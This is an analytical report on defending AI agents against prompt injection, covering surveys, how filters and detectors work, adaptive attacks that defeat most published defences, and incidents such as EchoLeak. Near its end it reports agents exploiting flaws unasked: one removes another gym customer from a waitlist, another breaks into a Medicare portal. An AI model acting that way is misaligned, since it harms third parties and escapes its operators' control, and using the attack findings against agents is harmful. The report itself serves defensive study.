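These counts cover only documented safeguards, and some vendors may well isolate their agents without publishing how. The researchers used only public information and did not test the products. They wrote "None found" where they had found nothing and "None" only where they had confirmed absence. They gave the companies four weeks to correct the entries before publication, but only four of the 30 sent substantive comments. The nine products with documented sandboxing are therefore best read as a minimum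 for the end of 2025, when the researchers stopped collecting data. The AI Agent Index website is still headed "Updated 2025 Edition", so there is no newer count to compare.

Documented safeguards may not work either. Neelou and colleagues credited products with the defences their vendors claim, but 83% of those credits had no public evidence behind them. Isolating the agent's actions does the most to limit damage, yet it was among the hardest defences to verify. Help Net Security calls the project independent, but a security company has an interest in finding products insecure. The project also chose the weights behind its scores, so the 83% figure is more useful than the rankings.

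### How deployed teams handle security

Pan and colleagues conclude from their interviews that teams currently put quality and correctness ahead of security. Their survey is weaker evidence on this point because it did not list security as a separate option. It grouped robustness against attackers with testing and connections to older software under "system integration and validation", and privacy under compliance, so respondents who worried mostly about prompt injection had no obvious option to choose. The survey results do seem consistent with the interviews, since 38% of respondents ranked "core technical performance", which includes reliability, as their biggest challenge, against 17% for compliance and user trust and 3% for transparency and governance.

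Putting correctness first did not leave all of the teams unprotected. Many of them treat security as a by-product of a restricted design:

- Six teams use read-only agents.
- Three run the agent in a sandbox or simulation. One of these agents rewrites software in a copy of the real system, and the changes go live only after automatic checks.
- One team built its own simplified API between the agent and the production tools, so the agent never gets at the tools themselves.
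- One team gives the agent the same role-based permissions as its user.

The team with the simplified API also appears to be one of the six with read-only agents, so these measures cover at most ten of the 20 teams. Companies chose whether to take part, and those with embarrassing practices had good reason to refuse. Pan and colleagues present the interviews as evidence of how practitioners approach the problem, not as an estimate of how common each practice is.

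As a softer safeguard, some teams deploy inside the company first. Employees are the main users of 52% of the surveyed systems. Internal deployment reduces the damage from ordinary mistakes because colleagues can notice them. It helps much less against indirect prompt injection, because outsiders can still reach the agent. Only employees use the accounts assistant, but any stranger can send it an email. Read-only access also leaves a gap, since a read-only agent can still meet all three conditions of Willison's lethal trifecta. For privacy, the interviewed teams mostly use contracts that forbid the model provider to train on their data, but these don't protect the data from attackers.

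### Is prompt filtering the main safeguard?

The O'Reilly essay claims that most enterprise AI teams, if asked, would say they clean up inputs, strengthen the standing instructions and run classifiers over incoming content. IBM's *How to prevent prompt injection attacks* suggests that many organisations combine several measures because none is foolproof. Neither source gives figures to support its description.

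The closest thing to a measurement is a survey in VentureBeat's *OpenAI admits that prompt injection is here to stay*. The news site asked 100 technical decision-makers whether their organisation had bought and deployed a dedicated product for filtering prompts and detecting abuse. About a third (34.7%) said yes, and the other 65.3% said no or could not confirm it. (Exactly 100 respondents could not produce 34.7%, so the real number must have been slightly different.) The result shows that purchased filters are not yet standard. It does not show how many organisations filter at all, because a team that wrote its own filter or relied on its model provider's built-in one could truthfully answer no.

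Surveys from security vendors don't establish which safeguards companies typically use. NeuralTrust's *The State of AI Agent Security 2026* lists monitoring (42%), access control (38%) and data-loss prevention (31%) as the most common controls, and reports that a quarter of enterprises have no controls specific to AI. NeuralTrust sells security for AI agents, and it surveyed just over 160 security leaders, according to SecurityInfoWatch's *NeuralTrust Survey Finds CISOs Struggling to Secure AI Agents*. According to a report covered in TechInformed's *AI security plans outpace enterprise controls, report finds*, 17% of organisations use runtime controls broadly. But that figure combines input validation, output filtering and authorisation of tool use, so it doesn't distinguish companies that use a filter from those that set hard limits on payments.

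| Source | Sample | Prompt-level defences | Limits outside the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| VentureBeat | About 100 decision-makers | 34.7% bought a filtering product | Not part of the question |
| NeuralTrust | More than 160 security leaders | Not among the three most common controls | 38% access control |
| Staufer and colleagues | 30 products, public documents | 7 document defences against prompt injection | 8 document limited permissions, 9 sandboxing |
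| Pan and colleagues | 20 interviewed teams | Some use guardrails in prompts, no count | 6 read-only, 3 sandboxed, 1 simplified API, 1 role-based access |

These figures do not show that builders rely on filtering more than on other safeguards. The six read-only teams and the 37.2% of open-source MCP applications with an approval step are direct evidence that not everyone depends on it. The claim that most organisations rely mainly on prompt filtering is currently asserted more often than it is measured. To test it, a survey would have to count the organisations that have a filter but no effective limit on what the agent can do, and none of these sources does so.

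Some builders do concentrate their safeguards on the input or the prompt. Neelou and colleagues found that the defences of general assistants such as chatbots focus on the input, with little investment in isolation or control of actions. Some of the interviewed teams also restrain their agents through the prompt, which grows as they add guardrails and exceptions. In the survey, about one deployed agent in eight had a standing prompt of more than 10,000 tokens. There is a similar emphasis in research. Hong and colleagues reviewed 80 benchmarks for agent security and safety and concluded that the field emphasises training and checks by other models while it overlooks safeguards written in ordinary program code. People who read mostly research papers could easily assume that companies do the same.

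### Independent figures and the gap between policy and practice

Many of the available surveys have a sponsor with something to sell. The company Token paid for Cloud Security Alliance's *82% of Enterprises Have Unknown AI Agents in Their Environments*, which draws on 418 responses from January 2026, and helped write the questionnaire. Netskope (2026), a security vendor, draws on a sample of 1,253 professionals and concludes that existing controls have not yet caught up with misuse by people, let alone by autonomous agents. Both findings may be correct, but a vendor has little reason to ask questions that might show its customers are well protected.

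Ipsos surveyed a representative sample of 2,112 UK businesses between August and December 2025 for the British government's *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* (DSIT and Home Office, 2026). About a third (31%) were using AI, adopting it or considering it, and 24% of these had any cyber security practice for its risks. That share is low, but the group includes firms that had not yet started using AI and firms that use only a chatbot. By comparison, 73% of all businesses restricted administrator rights to specific users. Many companies therefore already apply a basic form of least privilege to their staff, and could extend it to agents without buying anything new.

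Even honest answers about safeguards can describe policy rather than practice. *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (2026), a study of staff who monitor companies for cyberattacks, found that the safeguards they recommended often differed from the ones they had deployed. For example, some proposed training the model further, but none had done so. One participant described colleagues who forwarded data to their private email accounts so that they could use ChatGPT despite the rules. A manager there could have accurately reported a policy on AI use that some staff were breaking.

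Where the software is public, researchers can avoid this problem by reading it. *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Quality Assurance Practices and Gaps* (2026) took its information on safeguards from the repositories of 157 open-source agents rather than from developers' own accounts. It recommends that developers tie each safeguard and test to the point where the agent reaches a sensitive action, because a check elsewhere in the program may not run when it is needed. For private systems, researchers need to be given access. Pan and colleagues are now working on direct audits of deployed agents, which could show whether an agent described as read-only really has a read-only login.

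## How prompt-level defences work and how they fare in tests

An agent that pays invoices needs more than read-only access, so its builders often also try to keep hostile text from reaching the model or influencing it. They can warn the model, mark the untrusted text, run a detector over it first, or train the model to give some sources more weight than others. None of these measures changes what the agent is permitted to do, so if they fail, the agent can still make payments.

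### Warnings and markings

The simplest defence is a warning in the system message that tells the model to treat emails as information and not to follow instructions in them. A developer can write one in a minute and use it with any model. A variant called prompt sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text, so that the real task comes last. Google builds reminders into its Gemini models and calls this "security thought reinforcement". It also uses detectors, removes suspicious web addresses and asks the user to confirm.

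For a warning to work, the model has to recognise which instructions in an email the warning covers, and then give the warning more weight than those instructions. Recognising them is hard because suppliers' emails are full of requests. A supplier who asks for a copy of a payment confirmation is a stranger giving the assistant an instruction, but answering it is part of the assistant's job. A strict warning makes the assistant ignore such requests, while one with exceptions leaves the model to decide which requests the exceptions cover.

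Spotlighting uses special marks to show the model which text came from a tool. The program around the model adds the marks before putting the text in the context, and the system message defines marked text as data. This defence works only if the program marks the right text and the model acts on the marks. Marking is easy for an email that the program fetched itself, but harder when an employee copies the email into the chat window, because the text then arrives as part of the employee's own message.

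Spotlighting leaves all of the text in place, so a mistake does less harm than it would with a filter. The model can still find the due date in a marked email even if it treats the rest too cautiously.

### Separate detectors

A detector is a second program that examines text before the agent's model receives it. Most detectors that researchers have tested are small language models trained on both harmless text and known injections. When the accounts assistant opens an email, the surrounding program first passes it to the detector, which returns a score. If the score is above a threshold, the program withholds the email or stops the task. Some filters, such as DataFilter, try to delete only the suspicious passages and pass on the rest.

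With a lower threshold, the detector catches more attacks but also stops more genuine emails. The chance of a false alarm during a task grows with the number of texts the agent reads. If a detector wrongly flags 1% of harmless texts and the agent reads 20 of them, the chance of at least one false alarm is $1 - 0.99^{20}$, or about 18%, assuming the errors are independent.

In *AutoDojo*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) found that two detectors, PIGuard and ProtectAI, cut the share of ordinary tasks that agents completed by a quarter to a half when no attack was under way, because the detectors removed harmless content that the agents needed. An accounts department would probably soon switch off a detector that blocked so much routine work.

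Detectors also lack context, and a supplier and a fraudster can announce a change of bank in exactly the same words.

A few detectors rely on a test that the attacker is not supposed to know about. One, MELON, runs the agent twice, the second time with a neutral request in place of the user's. If the agent makes the same tool call both times, the call probably came from the text it read and not from the user. The method roughly doubles the number of model runs.

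### Training a model to rank instructions by source

Developers can also train the agent's model to rank instructions by source, usually with the system message first, the user's request second and text from tools last. To do this, a developer assembles many conversations in which these sources conflict. For example, an employee might ask for a summary of an email that contains instructions to do something else. The developer then adjusts the model until it reliably produces the summary.

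Google DeepMind (2025) used an automated attacker to generate indirect injections aimed at sensitive information, and trained Gemini to ignore them and carry on with the user's request. It reports that this "model hardening" lowered the attack success rate without much effect on normal tasks. According to TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*, OpenAI also has an automated attacker, GPT-Red, which it trained through self-play.

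A model trained this way must apply the ranking to attacks unlike those in its training. It must also keep using facts from low-ranked text, since the amount on an invoice reaches the model by the same route as an injection. An overtrained model may refuse legitimate requests. For example, if an employee asks it to work through a to-do list in a shared document, it may decline because the instructions come from a file.

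Ranking instructions by source also fails when the source is misleading. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, the test report released with the model in September, states that the model did about as well as its predecessor or better on every injection test, but was more likely than earlier models to follow malicious instructions in one situation. Digital Matters' *Claude Opus 5.5 Prompt Injection* (2026) identifies this as when users paste in the text themselves, though Digital Matters is a small technology blog. A plausible explanation is that the model treats pasted text as the user's own words and gives it the user's authority, but the cause may be something else.

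### How AgentDojo scores an attack and a task

*AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) is probably the benchmark researchers use most to compare defences for agents. It simulates settings such as a bank account and a Slack workspace, with working tools. Each security test combines a user task with an injection task. For example, the user might ask the agent to pay a bill stored in a file, while the attacker wants it to send money to a different account. The benchmark puts the attacker's text in something the agent will read, then lets the agent call tools and read their results until it finishes. The tool calls change the simulated account, so a program can check afterwards whether the bill was paid and whether the attacker got any money.

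This yields three figures:

- **Attack success rate** is the share of attacked test cases in which the agent completes the attacker's task.
- **Clean utility** is the share of runs without an attack in which the agent completes the user's task.
- **Utility under attack** is the same share when the hostile text is present.

A defence needs to score well on both security and usefulness, because an agent that refuses everything has an attack success rate of zero. The rate can also be low because the model is weak. If an agent tries to make a transfer for the attacker but can't complete it, the benchmark counts the attack as a failure.

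The AgentDojo benchmark came with ready-made attacks, but Debenedetti and colleagues designed it so that researchers could add attacks tailored to each defence. They wrote that it is "extremely easy" to build a defence that stops a particular attack but fails against others. Most researchers used only the ready-made attacks anyway, and their defences appeared very effective. Reported attack success rates were as low as 1% for both spotlighting and prompt sandwiching. The rates were 2% for MetaSecAlign, a model trained to resist injections, and 0% for PIGuard.

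### Twelve defences against attackers who adapt

An adaptive attacker knows or probes the defence and adjusts the attack to it. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defences against such attacks, ten designed to stop prompt injection and two to stop jailbreaking. The team included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and the paper later appeared at USENIX Security 2026, a leading security conference. The researchers attacked each defence with the method they thought most likely to work. These methods included automated search and reinforcement learning, in which a model improves its attacks by trial and error.

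Most of the 12 had originally reported attack success rates near zero. Under adaptive attack, most had rates above 90%:

- **Warnings and markings.** Attacks succeeded in more than 95% of test cases against both spotlighting and prompt sandwiching.
- **Training.** MetaSecAlign went from 2% to 96%. StruQ, which trains a model to keep instructions and data apart, failed in every case.
- **Detectors.** ProtectAI, PromptGuard and Google's Model Armor all let through more than 90%, and PIGuard 71%.
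- **Secret tests.** MELON let through 76% when the attacker knew nothing about it and 95% when the attacker knew exactly how it worked.

The trained defences probably failed because they had learned from a fixed collection of attacks. Nasr and colleagues point out that the same thing happened with image classifiers a decade ago. They note that only training that kept generating new attacks gave real resistance, and only to the kinds of attack used in training. Google's model hardening is closer to that approach. The news site SecurityWeek reports that in an email test, one adaptive attack succeeded 99.8% of the time against Gemini 2.0 and 53.6% of the time against Gemini 2.5. That is a real improvement, but an attack that works more than half the time is still a serious problem for an agent with a payment tool.

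The study tested each defence under roughly the conditions of its original paper, so the percentages don't rank the 12 against one another. Some of these tests are also far from an agent with real access. StruQ's, for instance, only checks whether the attacker can make the model print a fixed phrase. The researchers used a large computing budget to find out whether each defence could be broken at all. A company might reasonably accept a defence that costs an attacker thousands of pounds per success, but neither the study nor the papers that had reported near-zero rates give that cost.

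Nasr and colleagues also held an online competition in which more than 500 people attacked the defended systems. Participants produced 265 successful attacks against spotlighting, 178 against prompt sandwiching and 69 against MELON. Even under the strictest detector setting, 123 attacks got through. Without the number of attempts, these counts don't show which defence is stronger. A more informative comparison used a selected set of scenarios, where the automated search succeeded in 69% and the participants as a group succeeded in all of them. The group needed only one success per scenario from several hundred people, but the company also faces many potential attackers, because anyone on the internet can write to the accounts mailbox.

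Adding more detectors did not solve the problem in these tests. The researchers still consider detectors useful because they are easy to install and they block unsophisticated attacks.

### The same filter at 0%, 28% and 71%

AutoDojo, the benchmark by Ma, Li and colleagues, uses an attacker with far fewer resources than three leading AI laboratories. The attacker cannot see inside the model, does not know which defence is in place, and learns only whether each attempt worked. A commercial language model revises the attack over just six rounds. The researchers consider this attacker realistic because anyone can rent a model and post text where an agent might read it. However, the test favours the attacker by assuming that the agent returns to the attacker's text repeatedly, which lets the attacker learn from earlier attempts.

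On agents that used GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, PIGuard blocked every fixed attack but let through 28.0% of the adaptive ones. DataFilter let through 12.6% of fixed attacks and 33.4% of adaptive ones, and ProtectAI let through 7.2% and 15.4%. Nasr and colleagues measured 71% for PIGuard with a stronger attacker, who could see the detector's score for each attempt. The underlying models also differed, so the three figures for PIGuard are not directly comparable. Still, a buyer who saw only the 0% result would have learned very little about the product.

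Results also depend heavily on the model behind the filter. GPT-4o mini dates from 2024, and with Google's more resistant Gemini 2.5 Flash, adaptive attacks succeeded against PIGuard only 4.6% of the time. The fixed attack succeeded against Claude Haiku 4.5 in 0.3% of cases with no defence, so any filter tested on that model would have looked nearly perfect. The 28% is best read as evidence that fixed tests mislead, not as an estimate of what a filter lets through in a current product.

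AutoDojo's most useful finding for people who deploy agents concerns how the user words a request. Ma, Li and colleagues sorted the benchmark's tasks by how much they left to outside content. Some requests specify everything, such as a change of address that includes the new address. Others name the action but leave the details to a document, such as a request to pay the bill in a file. The loosest requests tell the agent to do whatever is on a web page's to-do list.

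With PIGuard on GPT-4o mini, adaptive attacks succeeded in 17.3% of cases for fully specified requests and 54.2% for the loosest kind. ProtectAI and DataFilter let through between 46% and 54% of attacks on the loosest requests. These requests were also the most vulnerable to the fixed attack without a defence, which succeeded in 87.5% of cases, against 63.9% and 43.3% for the other two kinds. When a user asks the agent to act on whatever a page contains, outside instructions become a legitimate part of the task, so a filter that looks for instructions has little basis for separating malicious ones from legitimate ones. Defences that restrict the agent's tool calls did much better, and three of them kept attack success at or below 11% for every kind of request.

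For the accounts assistant, "Pay invoice 4417" is therefore a safer request than "deal with today's supplier emails", even with the same model and filter, but the second request is the one that saves the employee time.

### Developers' figures for recent models

The models in these academic tests are old by the standards of late 2026. Data on newer models comes mainly from their developers, who increasingly publish injection results in system cards. These developers' tests differ in the kind of attack, the setting and the number of attempts, so a figure is of little use without all three.

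Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5, from earlier in 2026, has the most detail. It covers coding, computer use (where the agent operates a graphical screen) and browser use. In the coding and computer-use tests, a tool from the security company Gray Swan makes 200 attempts per scenario. The browser test uses attacks from professional testers, with ten attempts per scenario. The table shows the share of attempts that succeeded, followed by the number of scenarios with at least one success. All models could reason before acting, which developers call "thinking".

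| Model | Coding | Computer use | Browser use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 7.03%, 23 of 40 | 7.14%, 7 of 14 | 31.5%, 81 of 129 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.56%, 13 of 40 | 0.54%, 1 of 14 | 3.70%, 11 of 129 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.31%, 7 of 40 | 2.25%, 4 of 14 | 0.93%, 9 of 129 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 0.45%, 8 of 40 | 0.82%, 4 of 14 | 29.7%, 71 of 129 |
| Claude Opus 5 with added safeguards | 0.18%, 4 of 40 | 0.25%, 1 of 14 | 0%, 0 of 129 |

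Opus 5 is far more resistant than Opus 4.8 in all three settings. But a model that resists attacks well in one setting may do poorly in another. Mythos 5 is among the most resistant models in coding, but almost a third of the browser attacks against it succeed. Thinking doesn't have a consistent effect. It lowered the attack success rate against Opus 4.8 from 17.44% to 7.03% in coding and raised it from 17.8% to 31.5% in the browser.

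Newer models don't always resist prompt injection better than older ones. VentureBeat reports that Opus 4.6, an older model, resisted all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment and, citing Anthropic's card, that Opus 4.8 resisted attacks less well in coding than Opus 4.7. Some of the difference may come from changes in the attacks, since developers update their tests between models.

For coding, the attacker had practised on the same scenarios but with earlier models. A determined attacker could tune the attacks to Opus 5, which suggests that the 0.56% figure is somewhat low. Anthropic stresses reasons it could be too high: real attackers usually don't know the exact deployment and can't make hundreds of attempts without someone noticing. Anthropic had also planned a live contest in which outsiders would attack Opus 5 for rewards, but it was not ready when the card came out.

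The same card compares models from several developers on a Gray Swan benchmark, using attacks from a public competition. Attacks on Opus 5 succeeded 0.2% of the time with one attempt and 2.0% with 15. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the most capable of OpenAI's three GPT-5.6 models, the figures were 3.1% and 20.0%. The benchmark is less suitable for judging Gemini 3.1 Pro, because competitors developed their attacks on that model.

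OpenAI's own tests rank its models differently from the Gray Swan benchmark. In OpenAI's tests, TechRepublic reports, indirect attacks succeeded 3.77% of the time against Sol, 3.32% against Terra and 2.94% against Luna, the lowest rate of the three. On Gray Swan, Luna had the highest rate, at 43.9% within 15 attempts, compared with 30.4% for Terra. Companies that chose a model by its injection score would therefore choose differently depending on which results they used. OpenAI also reports that direct attacks succeeded against Sol only about 0.05% of the time, but that figure doesn't apply to the accounts assistant, which receives hostile text indirectly, by email.

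Google's documentation for Gemini 3 describes stronger resistance to prompt injection but gives no number, according to VentureBeat. VentureBeat also warns against comparing one company's robustness score of 0.963 with Anthropic's 31.5%, because the first is for known attacks in one setting and the second is for attackers who adapted in real time.

### The newest safeguards

Anthropic got its zero in the browser test using "auto mode", which the company calls its strongest set of safeguards. In this mode, probes check incoming tool results for signs of injection, and a classifier checks the agent's outgoing tool calls and blocks those that look dangerous. Anthropic argues that an attack has to defeat both checks and that they fail independently. If so, and each missed 5% of attacks, together they would miss 0.25%.

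There is some reason to believe this. The detectors that Nasr and colleagues stacked mostly examined the same kind of input, so one text could fool them all, whereas a payment to an unknown account looks odd however innocent the email was. But the classifier is a trained model rather than a fixed rule, so an attacker can try to mislead it too. The probes alone had mixed results. In coding, they cut Opus 5's attack success rate by about two thirds, but with Mythos 5 they barely changed it (0.45% to 0.41%). The number of scenarios with a successful attack on Mythos 5 rose from 8 to 11, probably by chance.

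Zero successes in 129 scenarios also does not rule out some risk. Anthropic selected the scenarios, so they were not a random sample of everything people do with a browser agent. Even if they had been, the result would be compatible, at the 95% confidence level, with attacks succeeding in up to 2.3% of situations. SnipVote's *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode* (2026), a machine-written digest of a post on Willison's blog, reports an attack on auto mode in Anthropic's coding agent that worked 80% of the time. The digest is a weak source, but even one such attack would mean that the browser result does not carry over to coding.

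### One attempt and many

Attackers can usually try more than once. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$ and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in $n$ attempts is

$$P(n) = 1 - (1-p)^n$$

because $(1-p)^n$ is the chance that all of them fail. Take the 0.2% that Opus 5 achieved for a single attempt on the Gray Swan benchmark. Fifteen attempts give a 3.0% chance of success, 100 attempts 18%, and 1,000 attempts 86%. An attacker reaches an even chance after 347 attempts. Sending 347 emails costs almost nothing, though a company might notice that many from one sender.

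Measured results are lower than the formula predicts, as the table shows. The figures come from Gray Swan tests, except those for Opus 4.6, which are for computer use without safeguards. The source for the Opus 4.5 figures is The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, and the source for the Opus 4.6 figures is VentureBeat.

| Model | One attempt | Number of attempts | Formula | Measured |
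|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 10 | 38.2% | 33.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 100 | 99.2% | 63% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 17.8% | 200 | Over 99.9% | 78.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 15 | 7.2% | 5.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 15 | 3.0% | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 15 | 37.6% | 20.0% |

The likeliest reason is that scenarios differ. Some are easy to attack and others nearly impossible, and $p$ is only the average. If scenario $i$ has its own success rate $p_i$, and $\bar p$ is the mean over $m$ scenarios, then

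$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\left[1-(1-p_i)^n\right] \;\le\; 1-(1-\bar p)^n$$

with equality for $n > 1$ only if all scenarios are equally vulnerable. Once an attacker has broken the easy scenarios, further successes in them don't add to the count, and the hard ones stay unbroken.

Opus 5's result in computer use is an extreme case. About 15 of 2,800 attempts (0.54%) succeeded, all in one of the 14 scenarios, where roughly 7.5% of attempts worked. With an even spread, the formula predicts at least one success in about nine scenarios. A company can't tell from the average whether its agent resembles the scenario where attempts succeeded, which would put it in much more danger than the average suggests, or the other 13, which would put it in much less.

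Attempts can also depend on each other in ways that favour the attacker. An attacker who learns from each failure makes better attempts later, so the true chance of success can rise faster than the formula predicts. A successful text may also work on many companies that use the same model, so their losses would come together rather than spread out like those from independent accidents. However, resending an identical email to a model that always gives the same output does not improve the attacker's chance. Defenders can also reduce that chance by blocking a sender after the first suspicious message.

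### What lower rates are worth

Progress against prompt injection has been large, though for the reasons above it goes too far to call the problem solved. The Decoder was more optimistic about Opus 5. Its headline suggested that the model may have solved prompt injection in browsers, and it called the result a big deal because OpenAI had admitted the previous December that the problem may never be fully solved. Some of the progress is also reaching cheap models, which companies use for quick, repetitive work. *Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports this for Claude Haiku 5.5, released in October.

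Many attacks are also opportunistic. An attacker might plant the same text on a thousand web pages, or send it to a thousand companies, to find whoever is vulnerable. If the attack works against 3.7% of agents instead of 31.5%, about 280 fewer companies in a thousand lose data or money. Security teams accept imperfect spam filters and virus scanners for the same reason. A lower rate also forces a determined attacker to make more attempts, which gives people more chances to notice.

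Whether an attack success rate is low enough depends on how much each successful attack costs. Suppose the accounts assistant faces 50 serious attacks a year and each successful one costs the company £20,000. The expected annual loss is £315,000 at Opus 4.8's browser rate of 31.5%, and £37,000 at Opus 5's 3.7%. These rates come from a different kind of agent, so the sums are only illustrative. If the bank's software capped the assistant's transfers at £1,000 a day, and the company noticed each theft within the day, the expected annual loss would fall to £15,750 with Opus 4.8 and £1,850 with Opus 5.

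## Reported incidents involving agents with real access

Attack success rates come from tests that usually simulate the bank account or mailbox. Incident reports concern agents that could reach real ones, but they vary in what they prove. Researchers who demonstrate an attack on a product show that someone could have done harm with it, while a report from an operator or victim shows that harm, or at least an intrusion, occurred. The choice of safeguard also depends on the cause, and several of the most serious cases of 2026 involved no hostile text.

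### EchoLeak in Microsoft 365 Copilot

Microsoft 365 Copilot is an assistant built into Outlook, Teams and Microsoft's other office software. It can read its user's email and every file the user can open. In January 2025 researchers at Aim Security found that a single email from a stranger could make Copilot leak internal data, and reported this privately to Microsoft. They named the flaw EchoLeak, and it is listed as CVE-2025-32711 in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities. Reddy and Gujral (2025) analyse the flaw in *EchoLeak*, using Aim's published account.

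The attack could work when the victim asked Copilot an ordinary work question and Copilot retrieved the stranger's email while answering it. The victim did not have to click on anything. Data could get out even though Copilot could not send email on its own, which illustrates how hard it is to remove the third condition of Willison's lethal trifecta.

In EchoLeak, three Microsoft safeguards failed to prevent the leak: a classifier that looked for injections in incoming text, a filter that removed outside links from Copilot's answers, and a browser rule that limited where an answer could load content from. Only the classifier was a prompt-level defence. The other two acted on the output and did not depend on the model's judgement, so the incident also shows that fixed rules can fail, because they block only what they were written to block.

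Reddy and Gujral think the more basic mistake was to put a stranger's email and the company's internal files into the same context, which they call a breach of least privilege. Microsoft's patches reportedly included options to keep outside messages away from Copilot in some situations, but Copilot may then miss relevant information. An office worker might accept that, but the accounts assistant could not do its job without reading suppliers' emails.

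Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in May 2025, and Aim published its findings in June. Microsoft had no evidence that anyone had exploited the flaw. Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first real-world exploit of its kind. "Real-world" here describes the product, since the only people known to have used the exploit are the researchers who found it. More than 10,000 businesses had adopted Copilot by mid-2024, and for the roughly four months between Aim's report to Microsoft and the fix, their protection depended partly on nobody else finding the flaw.

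### The demonstrations of July 2026

Constantin (2026) reports in *AI agent security* that four research teams broke AI agents, each in a different way, within about ten days in July 2026. Their methods included hijacking a browser assistant and "poisoned memory", or planting false or hostile material in what an agent stores for later use.

The browser assistant was Claude for Chrome, an Anthropic extension that can read a user's Gmail, Google Docs and Calendar. Manifold Security showed that another extension in the same browser could start some of the assistant's built-in tasks, including ones that read those accounts. The Hacker News (2026) more precisely limits this to extensions that can already run code on Claude's website, while Constantin writes that any installed extension could do it. Anthropic had restricted outside callers to a fixed set of tasks in May, but Manifold found that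 another extension could still start tasks from that set in the July release.

A filter for hostile text would not have helped because Anthropic itself had written the tasks. There was no reliable check that the user had started them, so the other extension could make the assistant use its access on the extension's behalf, which is known as a confused deputy problem.

By default, Claude for Chrome asks before it acts, so the user sees an approval box for a task they never requested and can refuse. Manifold rates the flaw as high severity in this case. If the user has switched on "Act without asking", the assistant reads the data silently, and Manifold rates the flaw as critical.

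AI browsers from other companies have similar weaknesses. *Yet another research breaks the hype bubble for AI browsers* (Priyadarshini, 2026) describes a test, published at the start of July, in which researchers could trick four of seven popular products into handing over personal data. Four in seven is a share of products, not an attack success rate, so it doesn't show how many attempts an attacker would need.

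### Alibaba Cloud's prompts and criminal interest

In early December 2026 a developer reported that the official command-line tool of Alibaba Cloud, the Chinese cloud provider, had returned instructions addressed to his AI agent when he made ordinary queries about his cloud services. According to The Hacker News' *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents* (2026), some replies included requests for the computer's login name and network address, the location of the project's code, and the agent's task, instructions, limits and tools. The queries required none of this information. An agent with access to a developer's computer could probably have supplied most of it.

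Alibaba Cloud confirmed that it had sent the text. It said the prompts were a countermeasure against suspected automated abuse, triggered by a high rate of requests, and promised to stop sending them in this form. This explanation is incomplete, because the developer also got the prompt in reply to a single request. An earlier hour of heavy use may have flagged his account, however. Another forum user could not reproduce the behaviour. The developer supplied no data, and there is no evidence that anyone else's agent did, but the company has not disclosed whether it received any.

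Unlike EchoLeak, this was a real attempt on a real user, but with no known loss. It came through a genuine connection to the cloud provider's official tool. OpenAI advised in 2023 that users take information only from trusted tools, and a careful company would have counted this tool among them. Knowing where a text came from is therefore not enough to decide whether an agent should act on it. A program outside the model could have limited the damage by letting the agent send data only to approved addresses, as long as the address in the prompt was not approved.

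*Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) reported in August that criminals were developing tools for indirect injection against AI agents. This is evidence of intent and effort, but the report does not document any victims or financial losses.

These reports mention no victims, which is only mildly reassuring. If a supplier's email tricked the accounts assistant into paying the wrong account, the bank would record a valid payment made with a valid token. The company might well attribute the loss to a clerical error or ordinary invoice fraud. To identify the cause, someone would have to keep the email and a log of the tool calls, and connect the two.

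### The gym-booking agent

In August 2026 Australian media reported that a man had asked OpenClaw, a general-purpose AI agent running on Anthropic's Claude, to book him into a popular morning gym class. According to Sharma (2026), in *AI agent hacks gym booking system*, the agent found a flaw in the gym's software and used it to reserve classes months earlier than the gym allowed. It then removed another customer from a waiting list, though the user had not asked it to. GovTech Review's *ASD says beware of AI agents taking unexpected actions* (2026) adds that the agent could not undo the removal.

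The harm was small, since one person lost a place in a queue. But a perfect injection filter would not have prevented it, because the agent's only instruction was a legitimate one from its own user, which it pursued too far.

The accounts assistant could do something similar. Suppose an employee tells it to make sure an urgent invoice is paid today, but the bank's daily limit leaves too little room. If the payment token also permits cancellations, the assistant could cancel another supplier's scheduled payment to make space, even if every email in its context is harmless.

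Two safeguards could have stopped the gym agent. KOTA's *AI agent hacks gym system to move up waitlist* (2026) locates the flaw in the booking system's authorisation checks, which decide whether a caller may make a particular change. A working check would have stopped one customer's account from altering another customer's place. An approval step on the user's side would have let him see the removal before it happened and refuse it. The gym was responsible for the first safeguard and the user for the second, and neither could rely on the other to have put theirs in place.

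### The Medicare portal

An agent entered an Australian government website in June 2026 after researchers at OpenAI gave it the harmless task of finding out about public spending on medicines. *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026) gives a timeline based on emails and text messages that the government released to parliament. Early on 19 June, the agent tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then used a security flaw to get behind the public pages of the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, a website with aggregate figures on health spending.

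There it read parts of the site's internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that it had accessed patient records, personal information or passwords, deleted anything, or kept a way back in. Australia's deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, called the information "not particularly sensitive". The government closed the portal, moved the data to more secure systems and ordered an inquiry, which will consider whether anyone committed an offence.

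AsiaOne's *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese* (2026) reports that the prime minister dated the breach to 18 July, but *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reports that he said June at his press conference. The parliamentary documents support June. It was still 18 June in the United States when the breach happened, so "July" is probably a slip.

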